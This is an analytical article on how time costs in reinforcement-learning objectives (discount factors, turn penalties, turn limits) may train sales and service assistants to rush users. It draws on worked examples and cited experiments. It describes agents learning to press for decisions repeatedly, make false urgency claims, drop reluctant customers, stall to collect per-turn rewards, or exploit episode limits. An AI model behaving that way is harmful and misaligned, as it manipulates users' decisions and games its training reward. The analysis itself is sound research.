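# How time pressure in training objectives affects whether AI assistants let people deliberate

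## What time pressure and deliberation mean for a conversational assistant

Conversational assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models. Companies use them to advise customers, handle complaints and sell. Developers often train or judge these assistants on how quickly they finish, which might lead them to hurry people into decisions they have not thought through. Researchers in several fields, from machine learning to consumer law, have studied parts of this possible effect, but combining their results requires a common set of terms.

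A customer whose phone contract has run out asks the assistant on the phone company's website which plan she should move to. It might reply, "The 24-month plan with a new handset suits you best, at £32 a month. Shall I sign you up now?" Or it might reply, "The 24-month plan is £32 a month with a new handset. If you keep your phone, a rolling plan with the same data is £12 a month, so over two years the handset costs you £480. Your current plan continues unchanged until you switch, so this can wait."

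Nothing in the shorter reply is false, and she may well want that plan, but it prompts her to commit before she has seen an alternative. If she says yes, the company makes its sale in a single exchange. After the longer reply, she may close the window, look at a rival's prices, and come back later or not at all. How developers measure an assistant's success affects which of these replies it tends to give.

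### How developers train an agent on whole conversations

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out actions, receives numerical scores called rewards, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) describe a version for conversations that closely fits the phone company example. The agent's action is a complete message, written in view of everything said so far. That message and the customer's reply make one turn, and the whole conversation is an episode. In the case Jiang and colleagues single out, the only reward comes when an outcome such as a purchase or a resolved complaint occurs, and the episode ends there. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over the conversation.

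Real customers are rarely available during training, so another language model usually plays the customer. In a common procedure, the agent holds several conversations from the same starting point. The developers' software scores each one, then adjusts the agent to make messages from higher-scoring conversations more likely and messages from lower-scoring ones less likely. If conversations with an early request for the sale score higher, early requests become more common, even if nobody tells the agent when to ask.

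Time can enter the score in three ways. A discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every turn of delay. A reward *r* that arrives in turn τ then contributes γ^(τ−1) × *r* to the return. Jiang and colleagues set γ at 0.9 so that the agent would reach good outcomes efficiently. A turn penalty is a fixed amount that the developers subtract for each turn. It was standard in the older systems that booked restaurants and hotels, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking*, base it on the assumption that "shorter dialogue is better". *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) still uses a turn penalty. It scores a conversation by how much of the needed content the final answer covers, minus a constant times the number of turns. A turn limit is the number of turns after which the developers cut a training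 conversation off and score it as it stands. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) stops its simulated conversations at six user turns.

Suppose a sale is worth 1. A sale in the third turn and the same sale in the eighth then bring these returns:

| Scoring rule | Sale in turn 3 | Sale in turn 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No cost on time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
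| Turn penalty of 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Turn limit of 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The figures depend heavily on settings that differ between projects. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) also set γ at 0.9 to train a telephone sales agent for a ByteDance car business, but they applied the discount to a turn-by-turn score that makes up a fifth of the reward. The outcome of the call makes up the rest. They also count each utterance as a turn, so their limits and discounts do not translate directly into Jiang and colleagues' units. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trains the agent to maximise task success while keeping total cost under a ceiling, rather than subtracting cost from the reward.

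*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) combines the number of turns and the length of the messages into an effort penalty between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.01 against 1 for the task. The training method compares each conversation's score with those of others that began from the same request, and divides the difference by the spread within the group. When some conversations in a group succeed and others fail, the penalty has almost no effect. When they all do equally well on the task, only effort separates their scores, and the division magnifies that difference. For a sales agent scored the same way, the pressure to be brief would be strongest with customers who were going to buy anyway.

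All these methods measure time in turns, not minutes. A customer who takes fifteen minutes to answer doesn't reduce the agent's reward, but asking what happens if she loses the handset uses a turn. If she leaves to compare prices and buys two days later in a new conversation, the agent may get no reward, because the episode in which it advised her ended without a sale. When developers choose to end an episode can therefore matter as much as the value of γ.

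### Why designers want speed, and why users often do too

Some of the reasons are financial. Each further turn runs the model again over a longer transcript, which costs money. Customer-service departments had targets for handling time long before they had language models, and they now apply them to AI tools. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), advisers at the cosmetics company used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code. They now type a prompt, which saves time without taking away any of the customer's time to think.

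In the phone business, companies can use customer service calls to sell. Verizon, the American carrier, reported in 2024 that two AI tools for its staff had cut two to four minutes from customer transactions. In April 2025 the journalist Kenrick Cai reported that an AI assistant for Verizon's service representatives had shortened calls and left them time to sell, and that sales through the 28,000-person service team had risen nearly 40% since its introduction. The head of Verizon's consumer business spoke of turning "customer care agents" into "selling agents". The sales figure comes from Verizon and has no comparison group, and these tools advise human staff rather than talk to customers. Still, a company that values both short calls and sales has an obvious use for an assistant that delivers both.

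A shorter conversation can serve the user well. Zeng and colleagues trained their assistant to predict how a user would respond to a draft and to revise the draft before showing it. Adding this training cut the number of user replies by 8% on coding tasks and 17% on writing tasks, and the results got better. Encouraging the assistant to ask more clarifying questions lowered its score in mathematics, coding and writing. The users were simulated, but having to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly is a familiar frustration. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, lists unnecessary check-ins and clarifying questions on simple tasks among the things that make an assistant annoying.

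İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, take the opposite side. They argue that both training and evaluation in this field favour quick, smooth conversation, and that when assumptions go unstated, a conversation may be short but end in a restaurant booking that does not suit the diner. They propose positive friction, which means deliberately slowing the interaction to help a person think. They concede that users may find it intrusive or unwelcome.

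### Deliberation, and what counts as pressure

Deliberation is a person's weighing of options before deciding, including time away from the conversation, such as reading a competitor's terms or sleeping on the decision. It has no set length. A customer who has compared plans all week can accept one in ten seconds after thorough deliberation, while another can answer a dozen needless questions without learning that a cheaper plan exists. The number of turns is therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant lets people deliberate. Better evidence is whether it mentions the alternatives, whether it tells the person when a choice can wait, and how it responds when the person wants to stop and think.

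A short answer doesn't by itself keep the customer from deliberating. If she asks which plan is cheapest for her usage, "the £12 rolling plan" is a complete answer, and she can still take as long as she likes to decide.

An assistant can tell a customer about a real deadline without pressuring her. If the price of her old plan goes up on 1 March, she needs to know, and an assistant that kept quiet for fear of seeming pushy would do her a disservice. Time-limited offers are more awkward, because the seller may have set the limit only to get an answer before the buyer looks elsewhere. An assistant that reports the limit accurately is still telling the truth, and any objection is to the company's offer.

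An urgency claim is any statement that time or stock is running out. It is false if, for example, the assistant says that a price ends tonight but the price list shows no end date. True and false claims are often worded identically, so a researcher needs the price list or stock record as well as the transcript to identify the false ones. Anthropic's document treats false urgency as a form of manipulation, and by default a business that builds a product on Claude cannot instruct the model to use it against users' interests.

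A decision demand is a message in which the agent asks a person to choose or commit now. The shorter reply in the phone example contains one. A single demand is unobjectionable, since a seller has to ask at some point whether the customer wants to buy. Enough repetition turns asking into pressing, though how many repeats that takes is a matter of convention. For example, the customer says she would like to compare prices, the assistant asks whether it should go ahead, she says she will think about it, and it asks again in friendlier words. A check for false statements could miss this, because every message may be true, but the repetition is visible in the transcript alone.

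An assistant pressures a person only when it falsely claims that a decision is urgent or repeatedly demands that they decide. Giving a brief answer or truthfully mentioning a deadline does not count as pressure, even when it leads to a quick decision.

### From the objective to the person

To say that time costs in training harm people's decisions is to make four claims:

1. The objective gives a higher return to an agent that obtains decisions sooner.
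2. Training on that objective makes the agent hastier than it would otherwise be.
3. The agent's haste reaches the person as pressure.
4. The person then decides worse than she would have with more time, or regrets the decision.

The arithmetic in the table supports the claim about the objective, at least for sales that would happen either way, but hesitant buyers complicate it. *SmartSalesBench* (Teja and Reddy, 2026) tested sales agents on simulated buyers instructed to resist. The agents closed a sale in 42.6% of conversations when they had twenty turns and in 16.1% when they had five. Under a tight limit, an agent that waits for such buyers to agree loses most of them. Training would therefore favour anything that gets buyers to agree sooner, provided that pushing works. If pushing drives buyers away, the same objective would train the agent to be patient.

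An agent can be pushy for reasons other than a time penalty in training, so pushiness alone doesn't show that the penalty caused it. Wang and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate some 50,000 real sales calls, and it could have picked up any pushiness in those calls before a discount factor played any part. A company can also instruct its assistant to close sales. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing the same agent trained with and without the time penalty. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) did something close to this with a model that questions a simulated user to solve a problem. With a reward for efficiency, the number of turns began to drop around the fortieth training step, and the model began to stop its questioning early and became less accurate on complex problems. Training did produce haste here, but the model cut short its own inquiry and did not pressure a user to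 choose anything.

Researchers who measure only the length of conversations can't tell how an agent saved turns. It may have drafted better, asked less, or pressed for an answer, and the turn count would look the same in each case. To find out, researchers have to read what the agent wrote. They then have to test the agent on people, because a simulated customer has no rival's website to visit and no bill to pay next month.

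Harm to the decision can mean two things, which do not always occur together. The customer may pick a plan that is worse by her own standards, such as the £32 contract when she did not want a new handset. Or she may later regret not waiting, even if the plan is reasonable. Some people who are pressured will suffer neither harm, because they would have chosen the same plan after a week's thought. To find out how many, researchers need a comparison group that had time to think. They also need to ask customers again after the first bills have arrived or the cooling-off period, when a buyer can cancel without giving a reason, has ended.

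## What discounting and turn costs reward in theory

When a customer hesitates, the agent can ask for a decision now or explain further first, and its return depends on how much the explanation raises the chance of a yes. Suppose the phone company's customer would accept the 24-month plan with probability 0.60 if the agent asked now, and with probability 0.70 if it first took four more turns to describe the plan and answer her questions. A sale is worth 1, a refusal 0, and her answer ends the conversation.

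### Pressing now or explaining first

If a conversation lasts T turns and the agent receives reward r_t in turn t, the return with discount factor γ and turn penalty c is

return = r_1 + γ × r_2 + γ^2 × r_3 + … + γ^(T−1) × r_T − c × T

Let p_now be the probability that the customer accepts if the agent asks in the current turn, and p_later the probability that she accepts if it asks after k more turns. Counting from the current turn, asking now has an expected return of p_now. Waiting multiplies the later chance by γ^k and adds k penalties. Pressing now therefore brings the higher return if

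p_now > γ^k × p_later − k × c

The turn in which the agent asks adds the same turn cost, c, in both cases, so that cost cancels out. "Pressing" in this inequality means only that the agent demands a decision now instead of explaining, which is ordinary selling if it happens once.

With the customer's figures, k is 4 and the results are as follows.

| Discount factor | Turn penalty | Press now | Explain first | Higher return |
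|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Explain |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Explain |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 | Press |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.46 | Press |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.62 | Explain |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.59 | Press |

The two options break even when γ^4 = 0.60/0.70, or γ ≈ 0.962. Without a discount, they break even at a penalty of 0.025 a turn, because four such penalties cancel the gain of 0.10. In the last row, the discount and the penalty together change the outcome, though each is too weak to change it alone.

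At the discount factor of 0.9 that Jiang and colleagues used, four turns of explanation would increase the expected discounted reward only if they raised the customer's chance of accepting from 0.60 to more than 0.91. If her initial chance were above 0.66, four turns of explanation would lower the expected reward even if they made the sale certain.

The calculation so far gives the agent a single chance to ask. Suppose instead that it can ask now and, if refused, explain for four turns and ask again. Suppose also that everyone who would accept now would still accept later, and that nobody minds being asked twice. The agent then gets 0.60 at once and the remaining 0.10 five turns later. With no discount, this plan ties with explaining first, at 0.70. For every γ below 1 it does better; at 0.99, it is worth 0.695, against 0.672 for explaining first. Even a mild discount therefore favours asking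 early and asking again, which turns an ordinary request for a decision into pressure. This result depends on refusals being harmless. At 0.99, the plan loses its advantage if the first request drives away about a quarter of the customers whom the explanation would have won over.

Explanation may not raise the chance of a sale. An honest account of the 24-month plan mentions the £12 rolling plan, and some customers who would have accepted the 24-month plan will choose the rolling plan instead. If p_later is lower than p_now, pressing the customer to decide now earns the higher return even without discounting (γ = 1) or a turn penalty. The incentive to press then comes from the reward for selling that particular plan, and discounting or a turn penalty only strengthens it.

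### The price of one more turn

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proved a more general result about how discounting affects returns when a task gets longer. Its agents operate apps on a user's behalf and can receive rewards at several points along the way. For any given turn, D is the sum of the rewards that arrive after some later point, each discounted back to the given turn. If one extra turn is inserted at that later point and changes nothing in the environment, every subsequent reward arrives one turn later and picks up another factor of γ. D therefore shrinks to γ × D, and the earlier turn's return falls by (1 − γ) × D. The loss is 5% of D when γ is 0.95 and zero when γ is 1.

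For example, with a discount factor of 0.95, the first turn's return is 0.698 if the conversation ends with a sale in the eighth turn. If the sale comes in the ninth turn, the return is 0.663.

Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". It depends on the number of turns, not their content, so a turn spent explaining the cancellation terms incurs the same tax as a turn of small talk. With a discount factor of 0.95, one more turn of explanation raises the discounted reward only if it lifts the customer's chance of accepting from 0.60 to above 0.63. Over four turns the tax compounds to 18.5%, which reduces the value of a 0.70 chance to 0.57.

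The turns before the insertion lose credit. If the agent opens by asking how much data the customer uses, that question earns less credit with each turn added later, however much it helped. Ma and colleagues checked this on groups of successful training attempts at the same task. At a γ of 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90% of groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts without a discount, that share fell to between 5% and 16%. Agents trained with the discount also took fewer turns and failed more of the harder tasks.

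A discount close enough to 1 avoids this trade. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, considered agents that earn 1 for success and 0 for failure and that choose from a finite set of policies, or ways of behaving. They proved that a threshold below 1 always exists. Above it, the policy with the highest return is always one with the highest probability of success, and the discount only breaks ties in favour of the quicker one. Below it, a quicker and less successful policy can win. Their approximation for γ near 1 makes the reason visible:

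return ≈ p × (1 − (1 − γ) × (L − 1))

Here p is the probability of success and L is the average length of successful attempts. As γ approaches 1, the term containing L has less effect and the ranking comes to depend on p.

For the phone customer, the threshold is the break-even value of 0.962. For a customer whom the same four turns would move only from 0.60 to 0.62, it is 0.992. A discount factor that is safe for all customers must exceed their highest threshold, so the customers whom explanation helps only a little determine how weak the discount must be. Ayoub and colleagues were training models to solve mathematics problems, where software can check each answer and show whether accuracy has dropped. But a company that trains a sales agent rarely knows how much a patient explanation would have helped the people who never received one.

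### How a discount differs from a penalty

Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per step as equivalent to a discount in their setting, but the two differ when conversations often fail. A discount shrinks the reward for success, so a conversation without a sale scores 0 whether it lasts two turns or twenty. A penalty of 0.025 per turn gives a two-turn failure −0.05 and a twenty-turn failure −0.50.

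A per-turn penalty can therefore make stopping early the best policy. Suppose a doubtful customer needs eight more turns, after which she would accept with probability 0.15. With a discount factor of 0.95, continuing is worth about 0.10. With a penalty of 0.025 per turn, continuing is worth −0.05, so the agent does better by ending the conversation at once, which scores 0.

A large enough penalty per step can make it best to finish quickly, even with a bad outcome. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives the textbook example of a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. One move in five goes sideways by accident. When the penalty is 0.04 per step, the best policy takes a long detour to stay away from the bad exit. When it is between about 0.09 and 0.43, the robot should take the shortest route to the good exit and risk landing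 in the bad one. Above about 1.63, it should generally head for the nearest exit, even if that is the one worth −1.

A conversation can also end in several ways. The agent can get the customer to agree, provoke her into refusing, transfer her to a colleague or refer her to the website. In the experiments in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents that received a negative reward on every step did well in environments where an episode ended only when the task was completed. Where an episode could end in other ways, they finished sooner but succeeded less often.

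When success brings the only reward, discounting alone cannot make quitting attractive, because the discounted reward is still positive. Discounting does shorten the effective horizon, the number of turns over which later events carry much weight. This horizon is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ^2 and so on, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 turns at a γ of 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Discounting also reduces the weight of later bad events. At a γ of 0.95, a complaint with a reward of −1 that comes twenty turns later lowers the return by only 0.36, whereas under a turn penalty alone it would lower the return by the full 1.

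Discounting matters more in longer conversations. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, capped their mathematics tasks at three turns, so a discount factor of 0.9 could reduce the final reward by at most 19%. Their model did slightly better with that factor than without discounting. In a twenty-turn conversation, the same factor would reduce the reward by about 86%.

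A discount also removes a share of the expected reward, so it removes the most when the customer is likely to buy. A penalty subtracts the same amount per turn for every customer, and the total can exceed the entire expected reward from a reluctant one. If four turns of explanation would raise a reluctant customer's chance of buying from 0.10 to 0.15, the expected reward for explaining is 0.12 at a γ of 0.95, still more than the 0.10 for asking immediately. With a penalty of 0.025 a turn, it is only 0.05, and the agent does better to ask immediately and accept the probable refusal.

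### Turn limits and customers who leave to think

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, which means no discounting, and developers seldom try other values. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) give a technical reason in *GEM*. A popular training method treats a whole conversation as one action, which leaves no separate turns to discount. They regard this as a defect because it removes the incentive to solve problems quickly. In their test, a model had to find a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. With γ below 1, it approached the roughly 5.6 turns that repeatedly halving the range requires. Speed does no harm in such a game, because a wrong guess yields information and the number doesn't change.

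Setting γ to 1 does not always remove the preference for brevity. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) analysed two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and found that both tend to favour shorter responses among successes and longer ones among failures. PPO does this because it averages over the length of the response, which dilutes the credit for a long success and the blame for a long failure. The researchers studied single answers to mathematics problems, but if developers treated a whole sales conversation as one response, the same averaging would reinforce a quick sale more strongly than a slow one, even though neither the reward nor the discount factor penalises delay. Liu and colleagues correct for a length bias of this kind in their version of GRPO.

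Liu and colleagues also report that developers who cannot discount adjust the turn limit to get efficient behaviour. An agent with five turns left can explain for four and ask in the fifth, so waiting is worth the full 0.70. With only four turns left, the same plan is worth nothing.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how the best action changes as a time limit approaches. In one environment, a driver sits behind a slow queue of cars, nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time, which ends the episode. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. With unlimited time, a driver who stays in the queue always arrives, while one who always overtakes crashes in about two attempts out of three. With one place to go and one move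 left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting succeeds 50% of the time. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to adjust its risks accordingly.

In another of their tests, a simulated one-legged robot had to travel as far as possible before time ran out. It learned to throw itself forward at the end in a "photo finish", because the fall would come after the episode ended. A sales agent could similarly learn to demand a decision in the last permitted turn, because it isn't penalized if the customer cancels the next day. The agent can count the turns in the transcript and, if the limit never changes, learn how many remain. After release there may be no limit, but an agent that learned to demand a decision in the sixth turn would probably keep doing so.

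Reinforcement learning has a standard way to avoid this distortion. *Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used software interface for training environments, distinguishes termination, when an episode is over and no further reward is possible, from truncation, when the experimenters stop it early. After a truncation, the training algorithm can add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot this way in episodes of only 200 steps, and it then kept going for at least a million steps.

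When a customer says she will think about it and closes the window, the conversation has been truncated, since she may still buy. A company's software will probably treat her departure as a termination. In Jiang and colleagues' price-haggling task, a conversation that reaches the turn limit scores 0, the same as a buyer's refusal, and the task has no separate outcome for a buyer who is still deciding.

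This accounting can matter more than any discount. Suppose the four turns of explanation end with the customer leaving to compare prices, and 70% of such customers later come back and buy. If the company scores every departure as a failure, explaining is worth 0. If it traces half of the later purchases to the original conversation, explaining is worth 0.35 with γ at 1 and less with any discount. Pressing is still worth 0.60, so training would favour it even though explaining sells more plans. The two options would break even if the company traced about 86% of the later purchases. Missing one purchase in seven therefore has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.962 over four turns, and missing half has the same effect as a factor of 0.84. The company can easily miss a purchase, for example when a customer returns on another device or signs up in a shop.

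The company does lose sales when customers leave and never buy. Gao notes that a discount factor of 0.9 can stand for a 10% chance of not reaching the next step. If 4% of customers gave up for good during each turn of explanation, only 85% would remain after four turns. Explaining would then sell to just under 60% of customers, slightly fewer than pressing. In a simulation where the customer never gives up, a discount can be a fair model of such losses. Records of real conversations already include these losses, so a discount would count them twice.

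A developer who treats departures as truncations has to assign each one a value that reflects the chance that the customer returns and buys. Estimating that chance requires records of which customers came back.

### When a cost on time does not favour pressing

In the inequality, p_now is the chance that a customer who has just been asked to commit says yes, and being asked can itself lower that chance. If the phone customer dislikes being rushed and her chance of accepting falls from 0.60 to 0.55, explaining has the higher value even at a γ of 0.95, where it is worth 0.57. The same discount can therefore reward patience with one customer and haste with another, and an agent that can tell them apart has reason to treat them differently.

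An agent can also avoid the trade by putting the whole explanation into one message. In the phone example, the longer reply uses a single turn to give the price, the alternative and the assurance that the decision can wait. With k at 0, neither a discount nor a turn penalty reduces its reward, and both favour it over a series of shorter messages with the same content. The advantage shrinks if developers penalise length as well as turns, as Zeng and colleagues did with their effort penalty.

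A hurried seller may make concessions instead of demands. Jiang and colleagues scored their seller by the sale price as a fraction of the listed price, with a discount factor of 0.9. Accepting $32 for a $40 item now scores 0.80, so waiting another turn scores higher only if the buyer will then pay more than $35.56. An agent that can change the price may close a sale fastest by offering the customer a better deal, but an assistant that sells phone plans at fixed prices cannot do this.

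A turn penalty may lead the agent to give up on reluctant customers, as in the example of the customer who needed eight more turns. She can then take as long as she wants to decide, but without the help she came for. If the reward depends on whether the customer is satisfied later, the agent gains little from an early yes that she comes to regret.

### What happens when every turn earns a reward

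Rewarding each turn to avoid the haste that a per-turn penalty can cause may make an agent stall instead. In Gao's grid, even a tiny positive reward per step makes the best policy avoid both exits forever. In the experiments in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, agents given positive rewards on every step failed to learn the task in any environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Pardo and colleagues saw a simulated robot learn to stay where it was and collect a bonus for remaining upright.

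The phone agent would have the same incentive. Suppose it earns 0.05 for every turn after the current one, and γ is 0.95. Talking indefinitely is worth 0.05 × 19, or 0.95, which exceeds the 0.70 it can expect from even a well-explained offer. If there is a turn limit and no discount, it does best to keep the customer talking and ask for the sale in the last turn, because it then collects every bonus.

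Developers can create this incentive without meaning to. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks that differ only in whether each step earns +1 or −1. Many programs that learn by imitation wrongly assign a value of zero to the end of an episode. The agent then prolongs the episode if its learned scores for ordinary steps are mostly positive, because zero is worse than continuing, and stops early if they are mostly negative. Similarly, if a developer has software rate each of an assistant's messages from 0 to 1 and adds up the ratings, the assistant gets a bonus per turn, because even a mediocre extra message increases the total.

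An agent rewarded for each turn has no incentive to rush the customer, but it gains by keeping her in the conversation. It can spread the answer to a simple question over several turns, or raise a new topic just as she is about to leave to compare prices.

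## Experiments that train agents with a cost on time

Developers of dialogue systems have traditionally penalized agents for extra turns. Chen and colleagues noted in 2020 that the usual reward in older booking systems was a bonus for success minus a turn penalty. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) also subtracted a small amount for every turn "to discourage lengthy dialogues".

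The penalty made sense for the simulated users these systems were trained with. Tseng and colleagues' simulated user starts with a list of requirements, such as a hotel in the north of the city, and crosses each one off as it comes up. It never reconsiders whether to book a hotel, so extra turns cannot improve its decision. When a conversation with such a user runs long, the system has probably repeated a question or given a wrong answer.

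Tseng and colleagues also tried a reward that gave the system points for asking about a new requirement, finding a match or answering all the user's questions, and took points away for any other turn. When they trained the system and the simulated user together, 73.0% of conversations succeeded with this reward and 71.6% with the success bonus and turn penalty. When they trained only the system, the two rewards did about equally well. The system did no worse when only unproductive turns were penalized, but the rewards differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

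### What a discount did to agents that operate apps

Ma and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, changing only the discount factor in training. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. They illustrate the method with a request to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off two other alarms. After each turn, software checks how many of the requirements the agent has met. The agent earns part of its reward as it makes progress and the rest for completing the whole task.

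The experiments trained language models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 tasks and tested them on 168 others. Each setting had three training runs. The discount applied only to the credit for individual turns, not to the score for the whole attempt.

With γ at 1, the agents completed 71.5%, 78.2% and 78.7% of the test tasks, from the smallest model to the largest. With γ at 0.95, they completed 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1%. The smallest model's drop is not much larger than the variation between its discounted runs, but the other two models' drops of 10 and 13.5 points are harder to attribute to chance.

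Ma and colleagues also give results by task difficulty for the two smaller models. They sorted the tasks by how often agents trained with a standard method succeeded at them, so neither discount setting influenced the sorting.

| Model size and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
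| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

On easy tasks, the smaller model cut about three of its 18 turns and its success rate barely fell, so most of the turns it cut were probably unnecessary. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model cut seven of its 31 turns and its success rate halved. Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removes steps that the harder tasks require. They also write that success on easy tasks barely changed. This is true of the smaller model, but the larger model's success rate fell by nearly seven points.

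The same problem affected GiGPO, an earlier training method that uses a γ of 0.95 by default. According to Ma and colleagues, its developers adopted that value without testing alternatives. When Ma and colleagues set γ to 1, the completion rate rose from 57.0% to 74.4% for the largest model and from 69.8% to 75.3% for the middle one, but hardly changed for the smallest.

Ma and colleagues also tried applying the discount only when every attempt at a task had succeeded, so that it favoured the quickest of several good solutions. This made almost no difference to the smallest model's number of turns or success rate. The two larger models still completed about 4 percentage points fewer tasks than without any discount. Since this discount never directly rewarded a quick failure over a slow success, the drop may have come from habits that the models learned on tasks they could already do and carried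 over to the others.

These agents work alone once they have their instructions, so they had no chance to rush a person's decision. They saved turns by making fewer look-ups and taking fewer actions. An assistant on a phone company's website could similarly skip a step by recommending a plan without first checking how much data the customer uses. The customer wouldn't feel rushed but would be relying on worse advice.

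### Discounting in conversations with simulated users

A discount has also improved results in conversations. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five kinds of task with a simulated user, including planning a trip, carrying out customer requests and arguing a case. They tested the models on these tasks and three new ones. The agents could earn rewards during the conversation as well as at the end. Every conversation had a limit of 16 turns and no turn penalty.

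Agents did better when trained on whole-conversation scores with a discount than without one. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 across the eight tasks with the discount and 0.508 without it, and the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.527 with it and 0.466 without it. The discount improved the smaller model's score on all eight tasks and the larger model's on seven.

Agents trained with the discount also made progress sooner. Qian and colleagues calculated a second score that gives later rewards less weight, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.65 on it with the discount and 0.45 without. Yet the agents did not stop making progress earlier. The larger model earned its last reward after an average of 6.6 turns with the discount and 6.2 without, and the smaller model's averages were 6.1 and 5.4.

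The discount may have helped here but hurt in the app experiments partly because it was applied differently. Qian and colleagues used it to compare whole conversations, whereas Ma and colleagues used it to set the credit for single turns. When Qian and colleagues also discounted the credit for single turns, the average score fell slightly for the larger model, from 0.565 to 0.554, and more for the smaller one, from 0.527 to 0.490. The last useful turn also came earlier for both. This fits Ma and colleagues' result, although the change both introduced a discount and replaced equal credit for all turns with unequal credit.

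Whether agents asked clarifying questions depended more on how they received credit than on the discount. In one game, the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of, and a good question narrows the possibilities but earns no reward itself. When Qian and colleagues credited each turn only with its immediate reward, training quickly collapsed, and they dropped that scheme from the main comparison. The simplest remedy, giving every turn in a conversation equal credit, worked best. Similarly, when an assistant asks a phone customer about her data usage, the question is rewarded only if the developers' method credits it with some of the later reward.

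The persuasion task comes closest to selling. The agent argues against something the simulated user believes, and success depends on how far the user's attitude shifts. Discounting raised the larger model's score from 0.504 to 0.532 and the smaller one's from 0.452 to 0.464, which are small differences on a test of 42 cases. Qian and colleagues did not report how the agent shifted the user's attitude. It might have argued better or insisted more, and either would have earned the same reward.

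They also had people play two of the games with the trained agents. In the guessing game, the smaller model scored 0.61 with a simulated user and 0.78 with people, and the larger model scored 0.56 and 0.78. The simulated user mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and volunteered hints. The players had nothing to buy or decide, so the test provides little evidence about pressure, but it gives an idea of how much results with simulated users can differ from results with people, even in a simple game.

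Jiang and colleagues gave their agents a single reward at the end, with γ at 0.9, in six bargaining games that ranged from selling second-hand goods to negotiating job terms. The trained agents needed fewer turns, reached agreement at least as often and got better terms even before discounting. In four of the games, including the second-hand sales, the main change was reaching acceptable proposals faster. The agents asked what the other side cared about, proposed a complete agreement earlier and spent fewer turns on calculations and small concessions.

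These agents learned to make complete proposals sooner, and a complete proposal calls for a decision from the other side. Asking about priorities first may well have led to better proposals for both sides. Jiang and colleagues describe behaviour in the transcripts, but they did not count how often an agent repeated a proposal to someone who wanted time to think.

It is also impossible to tell from their results how much of the speed came from the discount, because they trained no agents with γ at 1. They did train some with γ at 0, the most impatient setting possible, where a message earned credit only if the next reply brought a reward. In the second-hand sales, these agents reached an average discounted return of 0.54, against 0.55 for the agents trained at 0.9 and 0.36 before training, so looking further ahead added almost nothing. It helped more in the job negotiation, which has five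 issues to settle, where the agents trained at 0.9 reached 0.35 and those trained at 0 reached 0.28.

### What sellers learn when their time is scarce

In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) assign a cost to salespeople's time. They worked with a European telecommunications company whose staff called mobile customers to offer them an electricity contract. Of 11,627 calls over a month, 5.5% ended in a sale. Successful calls lasted 630 seconds on average and failed calls 169, but failed calls were so common that they took up 82% of the time.

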